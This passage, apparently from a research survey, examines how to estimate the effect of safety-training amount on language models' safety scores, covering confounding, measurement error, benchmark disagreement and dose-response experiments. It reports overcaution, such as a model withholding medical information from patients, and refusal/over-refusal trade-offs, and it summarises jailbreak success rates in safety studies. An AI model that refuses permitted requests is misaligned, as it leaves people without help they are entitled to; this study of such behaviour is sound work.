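Distance from the base model is the only one of the four that outsiders can measure without the developer's records, provided that both sets of weights are public. One version is the size of the change in the weights. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers:

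KL = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the finished model, π₀ is the base model, and the average is over prompts x and the finished model's answers y. Both versions reflect all of post-training, including the chat and mathematics data, and depend on the learning rate.

Using distance as the dose can create confounding that was not there before. Imagine that developers set the true dose T at random, and that good tuning U also moves a model further from its base. In standardised units, let

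D = 0.6T + 0.6U + noise

Y = 0.2T + 0.4U + noise

where D is distance and Y is the safety score. The slope of Y on D is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, and tuning produces 0.24 of it. If safety training had no effect at all, the slope would still be 0.24. Measuring the distance only on harmful prompts is worse, because a model that has moved from answering them to refusing them has, by definition, a better safety score. Distance is more useful as a check on the records, since two variants of one base model with the same reported dose and very different distances probably had different training.

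### What an inaccurate dose costs

Suppose that an analyst has to estimate the dose from scattered remarks in technical reports. To see what the error costs, take the compute-and-tuning example and leave tuning aside:

T = 0.8C + noise

Y = 0.2T + 0.5C + noise

The dose T and compute C again have variance 1. With perfect records, the raw slope is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, and adjusting for compute gives the true effect of 0.20. Suppose instead that the recorded dose equals the true dose plus random noise that has variance 0.25 and is unrelated to anything else.

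The noise adds to the variance of the recorded dose but not to its covariance with the score. Without adjustment, the slope therefore shrinks to 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of its earlier value, from 0.60 to 0.48. Adjusting for compute removes the 0.64 of the dose's variance that compute explains and leaves all of the noise. The remaining variance is 0.36 of real variation and 0.25 of noise, so the adjusted slope is

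0.20 × 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.25) = 0.12

This is 59 percent of the true effect. Some of the missing effect appears in the coefficient on compute, which rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

The better the covariates predict the dose, the more of the remaining variation is measurement error. In the earlier example of two developers and four models, developer fixed effects absorb 64/65 of the variation in dose. An error of the same relative size, with a standard deviation of about 2,000 examples in this case, would shrink the estimated slope to only 6 percent of its true value. Collecting more models would not help, because the shrinkage is a bias rather than the result of chance. Fixed effects do remove errors that are the same for all of a developer's models. If an outsider overestimates every dose from one developer by 3,000 examples, that developer's intercept absorbs the mistake.

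An analyst who knows the variance of the error can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the adjusted slope by 0.59. The analyst can estimate that variance from fully open models, by guessing their doses from the same kind of public remarks and comparing the guesses with the actual doses. This works only if guesses about secretive developers' models are as accurate, which seems optimistic.

Errors can also be systematic. Someone who assigns a high dose to a model because it refuses a lot is using the outcome to measure the treatment, which will probably make the estimated slope too steep. Guessing the training data mix from text the model generates carries a similar risk.

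### What inaccurate compute costs

Random error in a confounder instead leaves part of the confounding in place. Suppose the recorded compute has the same noise, with variance 0.25, and the dose is measured exactly. After adjustment for recorded compute, the dose has a remaining variance of 0.488 and a remaining covariance with true compute of 0.16. The leftover bias is 0.5 × 0.16/0.488 = 0.16, down from 0.40 before adjustment. The estimated effect is 0.36, nearly twice the true effect.

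| Variable recorded with error | Slope without adjustment | Slope adjusted for recorded compute |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Dose | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Compute | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Dose and compute | 0.48 | 0.24 |

When safety-training intensity and compute are both measured with error, the adjusted slope is close to the true effect only because the shrinkage offsets most of the leftover confounding. With other error variances, the same analysis could give a slope that is much too high or much too low.

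Outside estimates of compute contain large errors. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

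The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of how much an estimate can change. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who calculates training compute from prices and hardware, had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models. After the disclosure, Nesov concluded that several of them had probably used less than 10²⁶. If so, the guess was at least three times too high for those models.

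A measurement error that affects one developer more than others can systematically bias the comparison. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a safety score, and that an analyst overstates one developer's compute threefold. When adjusting for compute, the analyst will attribute 10 × log₁₀ 3 = 4.8 too many points of that developer's score to it. If that developer also does the most safety training, the estimated effect of safety-training intensity will be too low.

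The definition of training compute is unsettled. Ren and colleagues used published figures where they existed and otherwise multiplied a model's parameters by its training tokens and by six, which gave them estimates for 21 of 26 chat models. The formula approximates only pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data, reward models, distillation and reasoning training, which regulators' counts often omit. A small model that learned from a large teacher may appear to have used little compute because the count leaves out the teacher's.

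Even exact compute would be an imperfect covariate if the confounder is the quality of the base model, because better algorithms let a developer get a stronger model from the same compute. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, captures some of that improvement. As Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, so using it as the covariate avoids the risk of adjusting for a mediator, which the finished model's capability might be.

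But pretraining loss does not reflect other differences in post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. An analyst who adjusted only for loss would treat the three models as alike and could credit safety training with improvements that came from other post-training. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure loss on different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

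### A correlation with capability is not yet confounding

The safety score also has problems, starting with its relation to capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured 71 percent of the variation in those tests among chat models, and correlated it with models' ranks on safety tests. The capability score had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, which also correlated strongly with compute. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of about 0.62 with both capability and compute. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

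These two tests rank models almost the same way capability tests do, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. Both tests reward answers that people like, which differs from testing whether a model refuses to help with a bomb. The models are also old now.

A high correlation is a good reason to suspect confounding, but it does not establish it. Confounding also requires compute to affect the dose, and a correlation between compute and safety contains no information about doses. In the notation used earlier, a is the effect of compute on the dose, γ its direct effect on the score, and τ the effect of the dose on the score. With no other confounders and all variables standardised, the correlation between compute and safety is γ + τa, and the confounding bias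 in the raw slope is γa. The two can come apart completely:

| Situation | a | γ | τ | Correlation of compute and safety | Confounding bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers ignore compute when they set the dose | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Compute improves safety only by paying for a larger dose | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Compute makes models less safe but pays for a larger dose | 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.13 |

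Picking a safety test that doesn't correlate with capability doesn't remove the need to adjust for compute. In the last row, compute and safety are uncorrelated, yet the raw slope is only 0.07 when the true effect is 0.20. Ren and colleagues want a low correlation because it suggests that the test measures something other than capability.

### Safety tests that disagree

Correlations from a small set of models can also disappear when the set grows. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models on R-Judge, the test that uses agents' records, and on AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful multi-step tasks. Models that did less harm on AgentHarm were worse at recognizing harmless records as safe on R-Judge, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This looked like a trade-off between safety and excessive caution, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

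Chance alone could produce the first result. For two unrelated rankings of n models, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the result for 18 models is unstable, since leaving out one developer's models changes it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. A study of safety-training doses with seven models would have the same noise, even without confounding.

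The scoring rules explain some of the disagreement between tests. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89, but the worst R-Judge score for recognizing harmless cases, at 0.04. AgentHarm's safety score is one minus the average share of each harmful task that the model completes, and it does not count refusals separately. A weak model that attempts a harmful task and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses.

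R-Judge's official metric, the F1 score, has the opposite flaw, because it gives a model little credit for recognising harmless records. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. A model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, and five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower. A model's F1 score could therefore rise even if more safety training only made it call everything unsafe.

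Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether tests of the same concept generally agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that had formatting problems or too little spread in scores, and correlated the models' rankings on the rest. Capability tests of the same concept, such as reasoning, consistently ranked the models similarly. Safety tests agreed much less. Among tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The findings held both for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

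Valid tests can still agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several dimensions, and that safe behaviour can depend on the user and the setting. But weak agreement means that "the effect on refusal" in a dose-response study is not one quantity, so two analysts with the same models and doses could find different curves if they chose different refusal tests.

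Agreement between two benchmarks can depend more on their format than on the concept they test. Desai and colleagues classified benchmark scoring as multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by another language model. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14).

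*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a study of models available in February 2026, compared multiple-choice and open-answer versions of the same questions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, five models averaged 83.0 percent safe answers with multiple choice and 99.2 percent with open answers. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the share of safe answers rose from 33.7 to 53.3 percent. More lenient grading of open answers is unlikely to explain these increases, because scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 9 points.

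None of the major model cards reviewed for the study stated which format the developer used. An analyst who collects scores from developers' own documents may therefore mistake a difference in format for an effect of safety training. Running every model on the same test with the same settings is much safer. This won't make up for a poor test, and the test that developers report may be poor. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result published with a commercial release, but Desai and colleagues found that it correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

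### One score for two effects

Averaging the results of conflicting safety tests can completely hide the effect of safety training. Suppose that raising the dose from 1,000 to 5,000 safety-training examples increases the share of harmful requests a model declines from 80 to 90 percent, but lowers the share of harmless requests it answers from 95 to 85 percent. The average of the two is 87.5 percent at both doses. If harmful requests get three times as much weight as harmless ones, the composite rises by 5 points, and if the weights are reversed, it falls by 5. The sign of the estimated effect therefore depends on a choice of weights that has nothing to do with the models.

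Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relation between models' scores on refusal and over-refusal tests, so models that decline more harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones. They also tested whether one underlying trait could predict models' answers on both kinds of test as well as two separate traits could. The single trait did worse for this pair than for any other pair of concepts. This relation across released models is a strong reason to measure the two outcomes separately, though it is not itself an effect of the safety-training dose.

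*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* goes further and argues that no composite of its four tests is reliable. It estimates the reliability of a composite at 0.000, on a scale where 1 means the composite ranks models consistently whichever tests go into it. With only six models, however, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.752, so a fairly reliable composite is still possible. Even a reliable composite could show no change when safety training reduces harmful answers and increases needless refusals by the same amount.

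## Regressions across released models and the experiments that checked them

No published study appears to regress a safety score on a recorded amount of safety training across released models, probably because few developers disclose that amount. Researchers have instead related safety scores to rougher features, such as a model's size or a guess at how much safety training it received. They have also related *capability* scores to compute, data and developer, and some of those relationships have been checked by experiment. The capability studies provide no evidence about the effect of safety training, but they test the method that a study of it would use.

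### A ranking in place of a dose

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) came closest to a dose regression. Before testing six models on medical questions, Gringras used public information about their post-training to rank them by how much safety training they had probably received. Gringras registered the prediction that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients than from doctors. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave a psychiatrist a schedule for tapering a patient off the sedative alprazolam but refused to give one to a patient in the same situation.

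The outcome was the difference in "omission harm", a score from 0 to 4 for leaving out what the user needs, between the patient's and the doctor's version of 22 matched cases:

| Model | Registered rank | Extra omission harm for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 (least safety training) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 (most) | 0.65 |

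GPT-5.2 had a safety-training rank of 5, but Gringras excluded it, as the registered plan specified, because it returned many empty answers to the doctors' questions. Among the other five models, the rank correlation between safety training and withholding was 0.10 (p = 0.475).

That result does not support the prediction, but it is hardly evidence against it either. With five models, the correlation could reach significance only at 0.9 or more, which requires the models to match the registered ranking exactly or with one pair of neighbours swapped. Only five of the 120 possible orderings do. The 90 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.85. Adding GPT-5.2 with its empty answers removed, which gives it a gap of 0.41, would raise the correlation to 0.49.

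The choice of judge matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers in the table, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash graded them instead, the gap was 0.06 for Opus and 0.83 for Llama 4. Under that judge, Llama 4, which had the least safety training, withheld far more selectively than Opus, which had the most.

A ranking also has no units, and Gringras did not adjust for any other features of the models. In a comparison outside the registered test, models ranked higher for safety training had lower average scores for actively dangerous advice, with a rank correlation of −0.77 across all six models. This correlation may overstate the benefit of safety training, because a model that knows less medicine may give more dangerous advice however much safety training it has had. Llama 4, at the bottom of the ranking, also left out the most when it answered doctors, which Gringras attributes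 to incompetence.

The regression by Nakao and Takemoto covers many more models but has no measure of safety training. It includes an intercept for each of four model families. Unlike the developer fixed effects described earlier, these intercepts were *random*. The software estimates how much families differ, and the less they differ, the more it shrinks each family's intercept toward the average. It estimated that families did not differ at all after accounting for size and release date, so every intercept shrank to the average, leaving an ordinary regression with no adjustment for family. Nakao and Takemoto treat the estimate of zero as only suggestive, since four families are too few to measure how much families vary.

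Their data also contain an example of a relationship that appears within developers but not in the pooled data. Across all 72 models they tested, the rate of obeying harmful instructions had almost no correlation with the rate of refusing harmless ones (−0.10). Among the seven Claude models the correlation was −0.89, and among the seven Gemini models it was −0.82. An analyst who pooled all the models would conclude that greater safety does not come with more over-refusal, but each of these two developers seems to have faced a steep trade-off.

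Larger safety comparisons also do not record how much safety training each model received. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open models from 13 families and attributes the safety of the top three to integrated reasoning and self-reflection. Two of those three are OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI may have given them more safety training than other developers gave theirs, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations without a record of the amounts.

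### LaLonde's test of adjustment

Economists faced the same question about adjustment in the 1980s. Robert LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986) tested adjustment using a programme that had offered subsidised jobs to people with poor work histories. The programme had chosen its participants by lottery, so the true effect was known within a margin of error. For men, it was a gain of about $886 in annual earnings.

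LaLonde then replaced the randomised control group with men from national surveys, as an analyst without an experiment would have to. In one survey, the raw comparison implied that the programme had reduced participants' earnings by more than $15,000 a year, because the men in the survey had much better jobs to begin with. Regression removed most of this error, but the adjusted estimates still varied widely with the choice of survey and regression model, and standard statistical checks did not reliably identify the ones near $886.

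Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed the data in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (2024). Modern weighting and doubly robust methods did much better than the regressions of the 1980s, and largely agreed with one another, once the sample was restricted to people with good counterparts in the other group. Imbens and Xu warn that this agreement doesn't prove the estimates are correct. In a placebo test, they applied the same methods to earnings from before the programme started, which it could not have affected, and still found apparent effects.

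Language models allow a similar placebo test wherever developers publish the base model. An analyst can score the base models on safety, then regress those scores on the dose of safety training each model later received, using the planned covariates. A clear slope would mean that the covariates leave some confounding. A flat slope would be some evidence against confounding from pretraining, but not from tuning during post-training, which doesn't affect the base model.

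### What compute, date and developer leave unexplained

The largest regression on training recipes so far comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They wanted to know whether leading developers have private techniques that others lack, or just more compute. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the outcome is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For a model with score y (a share between 0 and 1, corrected for guessing) and training compute c, they fit

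ln( y / (1 − y) ) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + period + developer + ε

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. "Period" is a separate intercept for each of three spans of time, and "developer" is a separate intercept for each of ten major developers and each of three groups of smaller ones. The residual ε is the part of the log-odds that the other terms don't account for.

A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds. Compute accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in scores, and 47 percent remained unexplained after all the controls. Mertens and colleagues express the unexplained differences in score as the extra compute that would produce them. Among the major developers, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as the model at the 10th percentile, after adjustment for compute, period and developer. In log-odds, that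 is 0.79 × log₁₀ 41 = 1.27, enough to raise a score from 30 to 60 percent. On a mathematics benchmark, the ratio was 186.

A safety regression with these controls would compare models that match on the controls but can still differ this much. The remaining variation would bias the estimated effect of a dose only if developers who get more out of their compute also tend to do more or less safety training than others, and there is no way to tell from the regression whether they do.

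Fine-tuning probably explains much of the leftover variation, because most of it is missing from the data. The public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores does not list the size of training sets, so Mertens and colleagues collected this by hand. They found it for 211 base models, which account for 770 entries on the leaderboard, and gave each fine-tuned model the token count of its base. Two models made from the same base therefore have the same recorded compute, however differently they were fine-tuned. This is reasonable for a study of compute, because fine-tuning uses few tokens compared with pretraining, and including them made no difference to the results where both counts were available. It would not work for a study of safety training, because the omitted tokens include the safety training whose effect the study is trying to estimate.

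The coefficient on compute also depends on which models are in the sample. Among 122 models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 1.10 in the log-odds for the smaller half but only 0.47 for the larger half. An analyst who assumed the same slope for both halves could again mistake compute's diminishing returns for an effect of safety-training intensity.

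### Data mix, and a small experiment to check it

Mertens and colleagues had no experiment to compare their results with, but Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They first collected 92 base models, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and recorded each one's architecture, size, number of training tokens and data mix. Then they trained decision-tree models to predict each language model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

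Many developers do not publish their full data mix, so Liu and colleagues added an indirect measure of it. They sampled 5,000 to 10,000 passages from each model using an empty prompt, then had another language model sort the passages into web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Where the true mix was known, this worked well for broad categories. The share of web-like passages correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in the training data. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched less closely. The method suits base models, which imitate their training text. Post-training changes how a model writes, so the method would be a poor way to estimate how many refusals a model was trained on.

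Adding these features to size and token count cut prediction error by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark. Models with 15 to 25 percent code in their pretraining data had the best balance between programming and language tasks. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

To check whether these patterns were causal, Liu and colleagues trained several 460-million-parameter models on different data mixes, each for 10 billion tokens. Models this small differ little in accuracy, so the main comparison used a loss that measures how strongly a model prefers wrong answers. The results for code agreed with the regression, and so did most of the results for web text. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the loss was slightly lower with 50 percent web text than with 30 percent, although accuracy moved in the predicted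 direction.

This is encouraging, but the test was not hard. Earlier experiments had already put the best share of code at around 25 percent, so that pattern was the most likely to be confirmed. The largest model in the regression has about 240 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. The experiment checked the direction of an effect and the rough location of the optimum, but not the size of the effect at full scale. The single exception was also on the benchmark most closely related to safety.

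Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experimental validation and that developers are selective about which models they release. No correction can recover the designs that developers tried but never released. Liu and colleagues did try to correct for one form of publication bias, in which results that look impressive because of noise get more attention, and still found that architectural choices such as the type of positional encoding had only small effects.

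### Newer models and practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, questioned what was then a widely held belief, that newer models make better use of compute. They scored 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

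Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c₀ is the compute below which models score at chance, and r is chance accuracy. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at equal compute. The estimated θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, and the regressions explained more than 90 percent of the variation in scores.

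Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models had simply had more practice at this kind of question. Around the end of 2023, developers had begun to mix instructions and question-and-answer text into pretraining, and to choose their data by how well it raised benchmark scores. This is an unrecorded training choice that varies with release date. It isn't cheating, since the models need not have seen the test questions.

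The researchers could not measure how much each model had already been trained for the benchmarks, so they tried to even out the differences by giving every model the same extra fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less, and the newer models' lead shrank to a small, statistically insignificant difference.

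A second experiment makes it less likely that scores were equal after fine-tuning for some other reason, such as a ceiling that all models reach. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only the older models and fine-tuned one copy of each on the same kind of data. The fine-tuned copies led the untouched ones by slightly more than newer models had led older ones, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the lead. Practice alone can therefore produce a gap of this size. When they rewrote two other benchmarks in multiple-choice format, newer models gained a lead that they had not had before. This suggests that the lead comes from practice with the format rather than memorised answers.

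The result bears on the regression by Mertens and colleagues, whose period intercepts imply that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. The regression also estimates that Microsoft is 60 times as efficient as small developers. Some of that difference may be real, but MMLU-Pro is also a multiple-choice test, and Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic data. Liu and colleagues noticed that Phi models given an empty prompt write an unusual number of question words, which suggests that their training data contained many questions and answers. An estimated developer effect can therefore come partly from practice on questions like those in the test.

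In a follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) extend the finding to fine-tuned models. They point out that equal fine-tuning needs suitable data, which many benchmarks lack, and that the choice of data affects the result. When they fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on a standard test varied by more than 16 percent.

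Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first trains on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each remaining question many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer, so no further answer key is needed. Wang and Heckel report that accuracy varies by less than 1 percent with the choice of the first question. Changing that question is a milder test than changing the whole dataset, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

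They applied the procedure to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and to several versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions were ahead by an average of 27 percent in the published results, but the procedure removed almost all of that lead. Only a version distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its advantage. All these models share one base, so researchers can mistake familiarity for ability even when they compare models with identical pretraining.

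### Why equal safety training would erase the dose

Giving every released model the same additional safety data before comparing them would not work as a remedy here, because the earlier differences in safety training are what researchers want to measure. Equal fine-tuning works in the capability studies because the researchers want to measure the effect of compute or age, and earlier differences in practice for the test get in the way. They add so much practice that those differences stop mattering.

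Suppose that the share of safe answers after d thousand safety examples is

95 − 45 e^(−d/4) percent

A model with a dose of 1 thousand examples scores 60 percent, and one with a dose of 5 thousand scores 82 percent. If both get another 20 thousand examples, their doses become 21 and 25 thousand, and they score 94.8 and 94.9 percent. The comparison is now fair, but it measures the effect only at the flat end of the curve. An analyst who concluded that the original difference of 4 thousand examples had no effect would be wrong by 22 points. If the curve were a straight line, adding the same number of examples to both models would change neither the gap nor any confounding.

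Each model's gain from the extra data, 35 points for the first and 13 for the second, is some evidence of its earlier dose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues interpret the large gains of older models this way. But the gain is a seriously flawed measure of dose in a regression, because a model that was already safe for other reasons would also gain little, and the analyst would record it as having had a lot of safety training.

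A narrower version equalises only familiarity with the test's format, using harmless questions. This doesn't change the number of safety examples, but it may still change their effect. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and it may not weaken all models equally. The majority-vote method would be worse, because it could turn a 20-point difference between models into a 100-point one. A model that refuses a harmful request 60 percent of the time would learn from its own majority answer to always refuse, and one that refuses 40 percent of the time would learn to always comply.

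### One quantity, estimated both ways

Whitfill gives the most direct comparison of an experimental estimate with an observational one. The data exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments and 0.04 in the regression by Ho and colleagues. Doubling the data removes 23 percent of the error that more data can remove if β is 0.37, but less than 3 percent if β is 0.04.

Whitfill derives the selection bias from a simplified equation for the error L of a model trained on D tokens in year Y:

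ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year Y − βε

where B is a constant and ε is the quality of the developer's algorithms compared with others that year, which the data do not record. A regression that leaves out ε has an omitted-variable bias, and its estimate of β tends to

β (1 + s)

where s is the slope of ε on ln D among models from the same year. A positive s gives data too much credit, and a negative s gives it too little.

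The formula also shows how strong selection must be to explain the whole discrepancy. Setting 0.37 (1 + s) equal to 0.04 gives s = −0.89. Among models of the same year, a developer with ten times as much data would need algorithms that use data about 7.8 times less efficiently, so the extra data would be worth only a 1.3-fold increase. Some trade-off of this kind is plausible, but one that cancels most of the benefit of more data is hard to believe. Selection is probably only part of the explanation, as Whitfill also allows.

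Errors in β carry over to the rate of algorithmic progress, which is β_year divided by β. Taken at face value, an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' data, a true β of 0.37 and true progress of 45 percent a year. Only the correlation between data and unrecorded quality varied:

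| Correlation of data with unrecorded quality | Estimated progress per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% |
| 0 (no selection) | about 45% |
| −0.5 | 93% |

The size of the error depends on how much the quality of algorithms varies within a year. Whitfill had to assume this variation and warns against taking the exact figures too seriously. The range is still worrying, because the regression has the right functional form and includes the year, and an analyst who saw only its output could not tell which row applied. An estimate of how much safer models become each year at a fixed dose of safety training would have the same weakness.

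Whitfill suggests randomising compute or algorithms, or finding something that shifts compute without affecting algorithms. Mertens and colleagues give each developer its own intercept, but this only partly removes the bias, which still arises when a developer improves its algorithms and then changes how much data it buys.

### Where the checks agreed and where they failed

| Relationship in released models | Experiment | Outcome |
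|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 percent code balances programming and language (Liu and colleagues) | New small models with different data mixes | Agreed |
| More web text goes with less truthfulness (Liu and colleagues) | New small models with different data mixes | Agreed on accuracy, not fully on loss |
| Newer models lead by 7 and 19 points at equal compute (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | The same fine-tuning for all models | Lead vanished |
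| Fine-tuned reasoning models lead their base by 27 percent (Wang and Heckel) | The same test-time training for all models | Lead mostly vanished, except after distillation |
| Data exponent of 0.04 (Whitfill, on Ho and colleagues) | Scaling experiments with fixed algorithms | Exponent of about 0.37 |

The regressions were best at estimating the direction in which a data choice changes a score and worst at estimating the size of the effect, which a developer needs to know when deciding how much safety data to buy. A close fit did not mean that a regression's estimates were reliable. The main coefficient disappeared in the regression that explained more than 90 percent of the variation. In both studies of practice for the test, the missing variable was something that developers had changed along with the feature of interest and had not reported in a usable form. Developers also change many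 other things along with safety training without reporting them in a usable form.

Five rows are too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Researchers tend to run an experiment when they already suspect an error or want to confirm their own result. The experiments are also imperfect checks, since results from small models may not hold for large ones.

For safety scores, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's comparison of a controlled pair of models with a production pair. Yuan and colleagues generally saw similar patterns in both. But a single production pair whose models differ in the type of safety training cannot show how well adjusting for other differences across many models would estimate the effect of safety-training intensity.

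A proper LaLonde test of regressions across released models is feasible. A laboratory would post-train many copies of one base model, each with a randomly chosen amount of safety data, to get an experimental dose-response curve. An analyst would then keep only the high-dose models, replace the low-dose ones with released models whose dose is public, and adjust for compute, data mix and developer. If the adjusted difference matched the experimental curve, and did so again with other base models, there would be some reason to trust such regressions. However, the comparison group would have to come from the few fully open projects, so success would be little evidence that adjustment works among commercial models.

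## Experiments that vary the amount of safety training

A developer that trains the same model several times, changing only the amount of safety data, does not have to assume exchangeability, because the runs otherwise differ only by chance. The average score at each dose then estimates E[Y(t) | X = x], the dose-response curve for one training recipe x. Since 2023, several teams have run such experiments on open models, mostly small ones. As the dose increases, safety usually improves quickly and then levels off, but the dose at which models start to refuse harmless requests varies widely between recipes.

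### Safety improves early, then levels off

In an early experiment that later teams have copied, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) fine-tuned three base models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on 20,000 general instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, apparently with one run for each number of safety examples.

Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness, as rated by another language model, began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The three models behaved very similarly. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2 percent without safety examples and 77.1 percent with 2,000.

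In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) saw the benefit of more safety examples level off even sooner. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples drawn from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. The models complied with at most 5 percent of the plainly harmful requests in a test called AdvBench after training on 256 examples, and at most 2 percent after training on 2,048. Compliance was already so low with 256 examples that this test could hardly show a benefit from using eight times as many.

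Kim and Kim also tried the models trained on 256 examples on a harder test, four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The models still complied with 13 to 27 percent of these on average, so the amount of training at which safety seems to saturate depends partly on the test.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, measured how the success rate of jailbreaks changes with the amount of safety training. They applied preference training, using pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. With up to about 6,500 pairs, the success rate fell by 10 to 30 points in tests on topics and attack styles that were absent from the training data. Most of the gain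 came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving roughly linearly. Meta and Alibaba had already given all four models some safety training, so the experiment measured the effect of adding to an unknown amount.

A rising curve can also reflect training that resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model on the rather different task of advising people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. A plot of the first test's score against the number of similar training cases would be a valid dose-response curve for that test, but weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

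### Needless refusals can keep rising

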